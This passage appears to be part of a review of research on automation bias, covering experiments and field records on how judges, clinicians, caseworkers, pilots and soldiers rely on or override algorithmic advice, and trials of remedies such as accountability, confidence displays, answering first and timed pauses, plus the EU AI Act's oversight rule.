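A larger experiment with serving personnel points towards too little reliance on AI. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of "Black Box Warfare", a study in which researchers rebuilt a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They report strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and less aversion when the system explained its recommendations.

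This task is the most realistic of those in the experiments described here, but "aversion" may be the wrong word for part of the result. A soldier may fully believe that the software has identified the target correctly and still reject the recommended strike because too many civilians would die. Comparing soldiers' responses to the software with their responses to an identical recommendation from a human officer would help to separate distrust of the machine from objection to the strike.

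### Workload, repetition and consequences

The teacher experiment showed participants the personnel evaluation and the score side by side in one table and gave them no other task. It is a poor test of automation bias as Mosier and Skitka described it, because participants didn't have to search for the contradictory evidence. It mainly tests whether people discount contradictory evidence they have already understood, which was the rarest kind of error among the AutoCAMS students.

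A real official might see the score on a summary screen and have to open another file to read the evaluation, which he might not do with 60 cases to finish that day. Evidence from another kind of work suggests that even small obstacles matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels supposedly suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort.

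The experiments also don't test repeated use. Participants made one decision about the teachers, up to three about the suspects and ten about the aircraft, whereas a benefits officer may see the same software's scores every day for years. Learned carelessness, if it exists, would have no time to develop in a survey. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recommend experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly, to see whether their trust and deference grow.

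Finally, nobody loses a job or a benefit because of an answer to a vignette, and nobody has to defend that answer to a manager. This could make surveys understate deference, because an official who wrongly overrides a fraud warning may have to explain why, while one who follows it can blame the software. Participants in the teacher experiment faced no such risk if they ignored the score.

The lack of consequences could also make people careless, as it might in a flight simulator. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) examined 13 studies, and nine found automation bias. Five of those nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found none all used experts on tasks from their own field. Thirteen studies are too few to establish why the results differed,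 particularly since other experiments have found that doctors often accept wrong advice in their own speciality.

Employers' rules also matter, but surveys usually leave them out. Selten and colleagues cite research on similar predictive policing systems in the Netherlands and Germany, which found that Dutch officers treated the system as a "helping hand" while German officers had less freedom to depart from its recommendations. A vignette in which participants can choose freely is closer to the Dutch arrangement.

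## Records of decision aids in everyday use

Workplace records cover real decisions by people who use an aid as part of their job, so they can fill some of the gaps that vignettes leave. But researchers didn't plant the errors in the advice, so they often can't tell which advice was wrong.

### Why agreement and override rates mislead

Organisations often measure reliance by counting how often staff follow an aid (the agreement rate) or reject its advice (the override rate). Neither rate measures automation bias. If a fraud score is right 95% of the time, an official who always follows it has an agreement rate of 100%, only five percentage points higher than that of an official who catches every mistake and accepts every correct score.

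People's decisions can also match advice they have never seen. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a risk-scoring system's recommendations. The decisions matched the recommendations in 70% of the cases where the judge had not received them.

A high override rate can reflect good or poor judgement. Suppose ten of 100 drug alerts warn of a real danger. A doctor who heeds those ten and dismisses the other 90 has an override rate of 90%, the same as a doctor who dismisses all ten real warnings and 80 of the others.

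To tell these people apart, researchers need to know when the advice was wrong, or what people would have decided without it. They can identify wrong advice when a technical fault has scrambled some scores. When an organisation introduces an aid in stages, they can compare the workplaces that have it with those still waiting for it. The best method is to show the advice in randomly chosen cases, so that the aided and unaided cases differ only by chance.

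### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Soon after an arrest, American judges decide whether to release the defendant before trial and whether to require money bail. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In the version the state introduced in March 2011, scores of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high. In June 2011 a new law made risk assessment mandatory, and judges began receiving a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

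The law professor Megan Stevenson studied what happened next in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reports that she found a 13-percentage-point rise in the share of people released without having to post bail, but more than half of this gain was gone by the start of 2016. The effect on release itself was smaller. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only four points, whereas full adherence would have raised it by 37.

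Kentucky's judges followed the recommendations less often as they gained experience, whereas the theory of learned carelessness predicts growing reliance. The feedback judges receive may explain this. They may hear about it if a defendant they released on a lenient recommendation commits another crime, but they never find out that a defendant they kept in jail could have been released safely.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of a lenient bail recommendation from that of the risk score behind it. Judges could already see the scores before June 2011. From that month, only defendants scoring below 14 received the recommendation. Albright compared how bail decisions changed on either side of this cut-off and found that the recommendation increased the share of lenient bail decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%.

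Some judges may not have consulted the risk levels before the law changed, so part of that increase could have come from new information. Albright therefore also looked at people accused of minor offences who had a score of zero. Judges could easily see that these defendants were low-risk, yet the share given lenient bail still rose by about 14 percentage points, from 66%.

She suggests that the recommendation protected judges, because the legislature that designed it would share the blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime. Judges may also have treated it as a statement of what the legislature wanted. Neither motive is automation bias, because a judge could study the whole file and still decide that following the recommendation was safer or more proper. Court records don't show whether a judge who followed the recommendation had studied the file or stopped reading at the score.

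### Race and the same risk score

Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. This gap resembles selective adherence, in which a judge accepts a low score more readily when the defendant is white.

Most of the gap, however, came from differences between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different response, the racial gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Stevenson had similarly found no change in racial disparities once she allowed for differences between courts.

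The disparity harmed Black defendants, whatever its source. But it is weak evidence that individual judges treated the same score differently according to race, as Green and Chen found lay people did. The gap arises mainly because some courts use the recommendations and others don't, so training judges to apply scores consistently within their own courtrooms would do little to reduce it.

### Showing judges a score at random

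In Dane County, Kosuke Imai and colleagues gave the judge a risk assessment in randomly selected cases (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). To their knowledge, the trial was the first of its kind in the criminal justice system. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and nine facts about criminal history. Another formula turns its scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

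Ben-Michael and colleagues published counts of each kind of decision in the trial's interim data, which are enough to calculate how the recommendation changed decisions.

| | Judge did not receive the assessment (943 cases) | Judge received it (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
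| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Receiving the assessment increased agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, so the 75.5% agreement rate alone would greatly overstate the tool's influence. The recommendation changed which defendants had to pay but had little effect on the overall share who did.

Whether the changes were improvements is harder to establish, because no one can observe how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Random assignment provides a way around it. If a mistake means either giving a signature bond to someone who then offends or demanding cash from someone who would have behaved, the share of mistakes is

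**(signature bond and offended) + (would have behaved on a signature bond) − (signature bond and behaved)**

The middle term is unknown, but it should be the same in both groups because assessments were assigned to cases at random. Subtracting one group's mistakes from the other's therefore cancels it. The same method works for missed court dates and violent offences.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. Decisions that moved towards the tool's recommendation apparently did about as much harm as good, although the study could have missed small effects of either kind. Following the tool every time would have been worse, so the judge's frequent disagreement with it was useful. The tool's recommendations were significantly less accurate than the judge's decisions on missed court dates and new violent crime, and it tended to recommend cash bail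 too often for people who would have behaved without it.

*Triage Score* (2026) describes a later trial in Utah, where judges made the first release decision from paper files and could also search a defendant's criminal history online. Comparing how often judges searched with and without a risk score would directly test whether the score replaces their own search for information.

### When judges overrule the algorithm

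Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached a much less favorable conclusion about judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, rejecting about 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

For each judge, the researchers compared the rate of misconduct (missing a court date or being rearrested) among released defendants with an estimate of the rate if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how defendants detained by one judge would have behaved if released by looking at similar people whom more lenient judges had released.

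About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. Both groups overrode it at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator could not have identified the better judges by counting overrides.

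More and less skilled judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the more skilled judges placed more importance on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

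The conflict with the Dane County results comes partly from different methods. Angelova and colleagues held each judge's release rate constant, so they tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Dane County researchers tested their tool's actual recommendations, including the point at which the formula switched from a signature bond to cash bail. A tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. The places and tools also differed, and *Judging Risk* found that judges elsewhere vary widely in how they use such scores.

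### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used records on the family to score each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be placed outside the home was high enough, the report carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

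The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the tool wrong information, often zeros in place of facts from the family's records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores. Most of the scores that workers had seen were equal or close to the recalculated ones, but some were badly wrong.

Workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but their choices became more closely aligned with risk. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

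The workers were good at avoiding omission errors. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated high-risk reports as often as if the mandatory label had appeared. Later decisions suggest they were right. In the same range of displayed scores, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the rest.

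The evidence on commission errors is more mixed. Workers investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were somewhat more sceptical of the wrong labels but still acted on most of them. Some of these reports would have deserved investigation anyway, and nobody knows how many of them workers would have investigated without the label. Below the highest scores, workers investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports correctly given the same score, as one would expect if they were following the score.

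De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can correct a machine's mistakes. The workers' decisions did correct them, but the workers may not have noticed that the score was wrong. They heard the caller's allegations and could open the family's records themselves. A worker who gave those sources due weight would have made better decisions than the faulty score alone would have led to, even without suspecting a fault.

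The researchers note that these workers learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might be less practised at reading the records. The comparison also treats the recalculated score as the right answer, but that score is only the prediction the tool should have displayed, and it can still be wrong about a particular child.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

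From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that 2% were placed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Clerks could change the computer's choice of profile, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that they did so in just under 1% of cases.

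Writers often cite this figure as evidence that human oversight of algorithms is a formality. AlgorithmWatch says it comes from early statistics, so it may not hold for later years. A likely original source is a 2014 report in which the labour ministry analysed the reasons for profile changes. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people.

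Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the clerks believed the computer. AlgorithmWatch says they mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that clerks were reluctant to override the algorithm's results even though they were critical of it.

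Some clerks also worked around the tool without formally correcting it. If a clerk chooses answers that will produce the profile she wants, the records show that she agreed with the computer. The true rate of disagreement was therefore probably higher than 1%, though nobody knows by how much.

Unemployed people had little protection from these incentives. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the unemployed had no right of appeal. Successful appeals would also have shown researchers some of the wrong profiles that clerks had accepted.

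### Drug alerts and mammograms in routine care

Hospital doctors override between 49% and 96% of the drug alerts they see, according to *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues. Someone has to review the patients' records to judge whether those overrides were right.

*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 prescribing alerts. Doctors overrode about 53% of them, and reviewers considered roughly half of the overrides they examined appropriate. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and alerts about kidney function at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%, but the reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. If these rates hold for all alerts of each type, doctors wrongly dismissed about 6% of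 the allergy alerts and 69% of the kidney alerts.

*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) compared mammography clinics that adopted computer-aided detection with clinics that did not. After adoption, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies increased by about a fifth, without a significant increase in sensitivity. This is consistent with radiologists acting on the software's false marks, although the study did not record which marks led to which recalls.

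Lehman and colleagues (2015) found no overall benefit from the software in a much larger set of digital mammograms. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was lower when they used it. The absence of marks could have reassured these readers, as in the experiments by Alberdi and colleagues, but the mammograms were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the two groups of mammograms could also explain the result.

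Newer AI has done better. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised more than 100,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the software helped radiologists read the mammograms and determined whether one or two of them read each case. If radiologists had been missing many cancers because the AI did not flag them, more women in that group should have developed symptoms of cancer after a clear result. The final results, published in 2026, show 1.55 cancers of this kind per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading, a difference that chance could explain.

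Korom and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to ordinary clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had software that used a language model to review their notes and alert them to possible mistakes. Clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These figures combine the effects of right and wrong advice, so they can't show how often clinicians accepted a bad suggestion.

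Losing unaided skill is different from following wrong advice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for some patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before the change and 22.4% after it. They had no AI advice during these procedures, so automation bias cannot directly explain the fall. Doctors may have become less practised at searching, but the patients or working conditions could also have changed. If skill does decline, an aid will look better in later comparisons because the unaided doctors will have become worse.

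### Routine airline flights

Airlines collect a lot of data on ordinary flights but publish little of it. Flight-data recorders capture what the aircraft and its controls did, but not whether a pilot checked a display against an independent source. In line-observation programmes, trained observers sit in the cockpit and note lapses, but airlines usually keep the results confidential.

One public exception is *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), by Dismukes and Berman, in which observers on 60 flights recorded 899 departures from procedure, 391 of them in monitoring. Lapses in checking are evidently common on flights that land safely, which could not be learned from accident investigations alone. The counts cannot be used to calculate a rate of automation bias, because they cover many kinds of monitoring and the automation was seldom wrong.

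### Comparing field results with experiments

Experiments and everyday records seem to contradict each other most sharply in prescribing. Lyell's students withheld a safe drug in 64% of scenarios after a false alert, while doctors at work dismiss most alerts. Years of pointless warnings probably explain much of the difference. But override statistics don't cover dangerous orders that triggered no alert, which the students missed 78% of the time. Doctors could ignore most alerts and still assume that an order without one is safe.

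The mammography results are easier to reconcile. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points for cancers that the AI missed. If seven in every 1,000 women screened have cancer and the AI misses one of the seven, that fall would mean about 0.3 fewer cancers detected per 1,000 women. An improvement in sensitivity of just over five points for the other six would offset it. A screening programme can therefore benefit overall even if its readers are still easily misled in the rare cases where the AI fails.

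The hotline workers were much less swayed by low scores than the students were by missing alerts. Both groups had access to information that contradicted the software. The most plausible reason for the difference is that the workers heard this information in the allegations as a normal part of taking the call, whereas the students had to decide to look up a drug and could finish the task without doing so.

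## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

Many remedies for automation bias try to get people to consider the evidence for themselves. The hotline workers were already in that position, because they heard the caller's allegations whether or not they meant to check the score. Other remedies try to help people judge how far to trust the aid. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts existing approaches into the same two groups.

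A fair trial of a remedy for over-reliance has to give people both correct and incorrect advice, to show whether the remedy also makes them reject correct advice. Some trials measure only whether people follow incorrect advice less often.

### Making people answer for their decisions

Holding pilots accountable made no significant difference in Mosier's 1998 experiment. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested more specific forms of accountability on 181 people who were not pilots. Participants made fewer errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not if they expected to answer for their speed.

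Checking a gauge takes time, so people who must justify slow responses have a reason to skip it. A benefits office that judges staff by the number of files they close is also holding them accountable for speed, the kind of accountability that failed. The pilots' different result is harder to explain. Professional pilots may already feel answerable for everything they do in a cockpit, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. The pilot study was also small enough to miss a moderate effect.

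Paying people for accuracy can also reduce over-reliance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice became more confident and less accurate, and almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer. When they were paid for accuracy, they relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. But the advice was usually wrong, so almost any fall in reliance would have improved their results. Payment might help less, or even do some harm, if the advice were usually right.

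Accountability can also increase deference if people must justify only their disagreements with the aid. The Polish job-centre clerks feared trouble with their supervisors if someone questioned a changed profile, and nobody asked them to defend the profiles they left unchanged. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy) describes the same worry about courts, where a judge might follow an algorithm to avoid punishment for departing from it. An agency could avoid this by asking staff to explain a random sample of all their decisions.

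### A second person, a briefing and a reminder

Skitka tested three remedies in one experiment with 144 students, who did the simulated flying task either alone or in pairs. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others were told that they must. A third group also received a briefing about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

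None of these measures affected omission errors. On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Only the training affected commission errors.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told that they must verify, and briefed on automation bias | 2.59 |

The briefed students followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those with ordinary training. Since the briefing included an order to verify, the gap between the last two rows is the best measure of the added effect of knowing about the bias. Skitka reports that this gap was statistically significant, but it does not appear to be, based on her published averages and standard deviations. If the three groups were the same size, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

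The reminder came with every instruction, right or wrong, so it did not help the students judge which ones to doubt. When the aid missed an event, it gave no instruction, so the reminder could not appear.

The second person was not an independent check either. The co-pilot watched the same screen, could not press the buttons and had 75 multiplication problems to solve. This reasonably imitates a busy cockpit, but we can learn little from it about a colleague who examines the evidence separately and reaches a conclusion before discussing it.

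In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported a parallel simulation with 48 professional pilots in two-person crews. The crews still made both kinds of error. Neither the briefing nor the prompts had a measurable effect, so the one encouraging result from the students did not appear among professionals. With so few crews, though, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

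### Practice in dividing attention

If people miss automation failures because other tasks take up their attention, practice in dividing their attention should help. One method is variable-priority training, in which people practice several tasks at once while an instructor changes which task matters most. There is little evidence on whether this makes people better at catching automation failures.

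Another approach is to return the automated task to the operator temporarily. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants monitor the engine gauges themselves for ten minutes in the middle of a session. The participants caught more failures after the automation resumed. However, an operator who is already overloaded could make mistakes while doing the task manually.

In the AutoCAMS experiments, letting students experience the aid's failures worked better than warning them, but it helped only with the kind of failure they had met. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians in simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice. A hospital that adopted this would need to include missing warnings as well as bad recommendations, and enough correct advice that trainees didn't just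 learn to reject all of it.

### Information instead of a recommendation

The icing experiment of 2001 suggested that wrong instructions from an aid do more harm than wrong information. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested this idea in a simulated military task, in which 18 participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One version of the aid organised the relevant information, while others recommended a choice, some more specifically than others. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

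Participants chose correctly 89% of the time without automation and 70% of the time when the aid was wrong. Accuracy fell most when the more reliable aid made a specific recommendation. With the less reliable aid, wrong information and wrong recommendations both reduced accuracy, so withholding the recommendation does not protect users from bad data.

Those two accuracy figures also set a minimum for the aid's reliability, by the same formula as for the icing aid. Even if right advice had eliminated errors completely, the aid would have improved accuracy only if

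**r > (30 − 11) / 30 ≈ 63%**

If the same rates held for both aids, the one that was right 60% of the time could not have been worth using for accuracy alone. The participants gained speed, because correct automation shortened their decisions. An organisation that replaces recommendations with information loses some of that time saving.

Later evidence for the rule is mixed. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied in-flight icing again, with 30 instructor pilots, and did not find the earlier disadvantage of command displays. The AutoCAMS students accepted a wrong diagnosis about as often when the aid only named the fault as when it offered to carry out the repair. Information may protect people mainly when they still have to work out a decision from it. A label such as "tail icing" leaves a trained pilot little to work out, since it implies a particular recovery.

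### Showing how confident the aid is

McGuirl and Sarter tested whether pilots use an aid better when they can see its confidence change. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its current assessment. Each pilot flew 28 simulated approaches. Those with the display stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their first response to icing when it wasn't working.

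An overall reliability figure is little help in judging a single case. A pilot who knows that an aid is right 80% of the time cannot tell which fifth of its outputs to distrust, and so must either follow them all or check them all. A display that updates the aid's estimated reliability for each case shows the pilot where checking is most likely to find an error, so the display need not lead pilots to reject much correct advice.

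A confidence display can reduce over-reliance only if the aid reports lower confidence when it is wrong. A biased model, or one receiving false data, may report the same confidence as usual. On the Royal Majesty, a confidence display based on agreement between the GPS and the autopilot would have reassured the officers all night.

### Explaining the advice

Recent experiments offer little evidence that explanations help people spot bad automated advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and paid online participants made decisions about tutoring with AI suggestions. Some saw only a label, while others also saw written reasoning or highlighted text. When the AI was wrong, people with suggestions of any form made more wrong decisions than people without them. With only a label, tutors made the wrong decision in 66% of these cases and online participants in about 76%.

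The form of an explanation can still matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists read a language model's reasoning in different formats. They did best with step-by-step reasoning. A differential diagnosis, which lists conditions that could explain the findings, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. One possible reason is that a list shows that alternatives were considered but gives the reader no step to test. Doctors' familiarity with the format may also have made it more convincing.

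According to *AI Watchdog*'s (2026) summary of five experiments with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem unaided. For example, if software draws a path through a maze, a person can trace the line to see whether it crosses a wall. But if it highlights part of an X-ray and labels it pneumonia, a doctor still has to read the X-ray to check the diagnosis.

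In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and another 210 to correct short texts. Participants received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. The researchers hoped that a partial explanation would make people finish the reasoning themselves. It did reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, but a full explanation reduced it more. Both tasks have answers that a person can check once the reasoning is shown, and leaving part of it out made the check harder.

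### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking people for their own answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system to interrupt automatic acceptance and make people think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

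The most relevant medical trial found no benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them physicians, though 18 were medical students in their final year. Half the participants heard each recording and answered before they saw the AI's recommendation, while the other half saw it first.

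All participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. During the experiment, its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero on the last ten. For those last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the group that answered before seeing the advice did worse than the other group, at 52% compared with 65%. That gap alone could be due to chance (p is about .09 from the published figures), but it does not suggest that answering first helped. This group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but participants changed enough of them after seeing the advice that their final accuracy fell below their unaided accuracy.

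Participants' confidence in their first answers fell even though the answers were no worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants read each disagreement as a sign of their own error, because they believed the AI was 96% accurate. Given that belief, deferring to the AI was reasonable. Answering first ensures that people form an opinion, but it doesn't give them a reason to keep it when the AI seems more accurate than they are.

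*AI Watchdog* reports a larger trial in which three forcing designs also failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with three "forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept advice. In the experiment, which had 199 participants, the designs required people to give their own answer first, request the advice, or wait for it. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than the explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy hard thinking (those with a high "need for cognition").

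Differences in what people knew may explain the disagreement. Making people think can help those who were too lazy to think about an easy question. A junior doctor who has listened carefully to a faint murmur and is still unsure has already thought about it, and needs either more skill or a reason to doubt the machine.

Schlicker and colleagues note that doctors who must always form their own opinion may keep their diagnostic skill for longer, though they would spend more time on each case. Their trial did not measure this possible benefit. The extra time matters because people tend to drop tools that demand effort. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the view that professionals in medicine or law may tolerate more friction than ordinary consumers.

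### Adding a pause

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested ten-second pauses that depended on how much users trusted the AI. When trust was above 8 on a ten-point scale, users had to wait after seeing the AI's recommendation before they could decide. This reduced inappropriate reliance and made final decisions more accurate. When trust was below 5, the screen displayed "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before showing the recommendation. This did not make users less likely to reject good recommendations.

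The successful version takes little time because it slows people down only when they are most likely to accept advice without examining it. Pausing on every case would take more time than it seems. Suppose an official sees 100 recommendations, five of them wrong, and a ten-second pause before each leads her to catch one of the five. The pauses add nearly 17 minutes of work to correct one error. That time is well spent if the error would have left a family without income, but not if it would only have misfiled a letter.

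A workplace would also need a way to tell when people trusted automated advice too much. Asking them is unreliable, because how much they say they trust the advice often doesn't match how much they check it. People who face the same pause every day may learn to use it to look at something else.

### Selective adherence in public bodies

Very little of this research concerns selective adherence. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat set out to test accountability as a remedy. They repeated their experiment on dismissing a teacher, but randomly assigned some participants to be accountable before they made their decisions. Their conference abstract describes the design but gives no results.

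Accountability could reduce or increase reliance on the algorithm here. Someone who must explain why she dismissed a teacher called El Amrani may look harder at the evidence, but she may also find that nobody will question her if she says the algorithm gave the teacher the lowest score. The outcome probably depends on whether the person she answers to knows about the personnel officer's evaluation. If the teacher with the Moroccan surname again always has the lowest score, selective adherence will be hard to distinguish from ordinary discrimination in the new experiment, as it was in the old one.

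The reversed result among Dutch civil servants after the benefits scandal is the closest evidence on the effect of awareness, but no one randomly chose which of them to make aware of discrimination.

Other experiments have rewarded people for finding and correcting an algorithm's biased predictions. This reduced bias without lowering accuracy, and people with a high need for cognition responded most. The experiments dealt with the algorithm's bias, however, and a person who corrects a skewed prediction may still be quicker to believe an accurate one about a group they dislike.

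### The EU rule on automation bias

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in policing, medicine and public benefits. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and disregard its output, and stop the system.

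These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that decide on benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

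In trials, making people aware of automation bias has done little on its own to reduce over-reliance. The briefing for students was only partly successful, the one for pilots had no measurable effect, and a warning alone had little effect on the AutoCAMS students.

Warnings about a particular system's errors have worked better than general warnings that people over-rely on tools. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told participants in a medical task what percentage of the AI's recommendations were wrong, expressed either as the AI's accuracy or as its risk of error. Emphasising the risk did more to reduce the AI's influence. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for British public bodies, cites early evidence from simulated trials that telling judges about the low accuracy of risk scores may also help. A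 judge can act more easily on a warning that a tool is wrong in one case in five than on a general one, because she doesn't have to decide whether she is one of the people who over-rely on tools.

Article 14 would be weak protection if a provider could satisfy it by adding a paragraph to the manual. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites legal scholars who think the Act does not deal adequately with automation bias. The article's other duties, particularly the one about understanding a system's limits, are more promising because they point towards showing users how confident the system is in each case and giving them practice with real failures. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, the Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately. This is a better arrangement than the one Skitka's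 crews worked under, provided the second person doesn't see the first one's answer.

### The case for and against relying on human oversight

In the heart-sound experiment, participants were still right in 58% of cases when the AI was wrong every time, so they prevented more than half of its errors. But when the AI was right 90% of the time, they were right in only 81% of cases, which is worse than the AI would have done alone.

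Whether such oversight is worth having depends on how often the system breaks down. Let m be the share of cases that arise while the AI is failing completely, and suppose that it is 90% accurate otherwise. People working with the AI are more accurate than the AI alone when

**81.45(1 − m) + 58.33m > 90(1 − m)**

which gives

**m > 0.128**

On these figures, oversight improves overall accuracy only if the system is in total failure for more than about 13% of cases, and no hospital would keep a system that failed so often. However, the estimate treats all errors alike, and sending home one patient with a serious heart defect because the AI is broken may matter more than making several unnecessary referrals. Nearly half of the participants also had no professional experience, and better overseers would lower the threshold.

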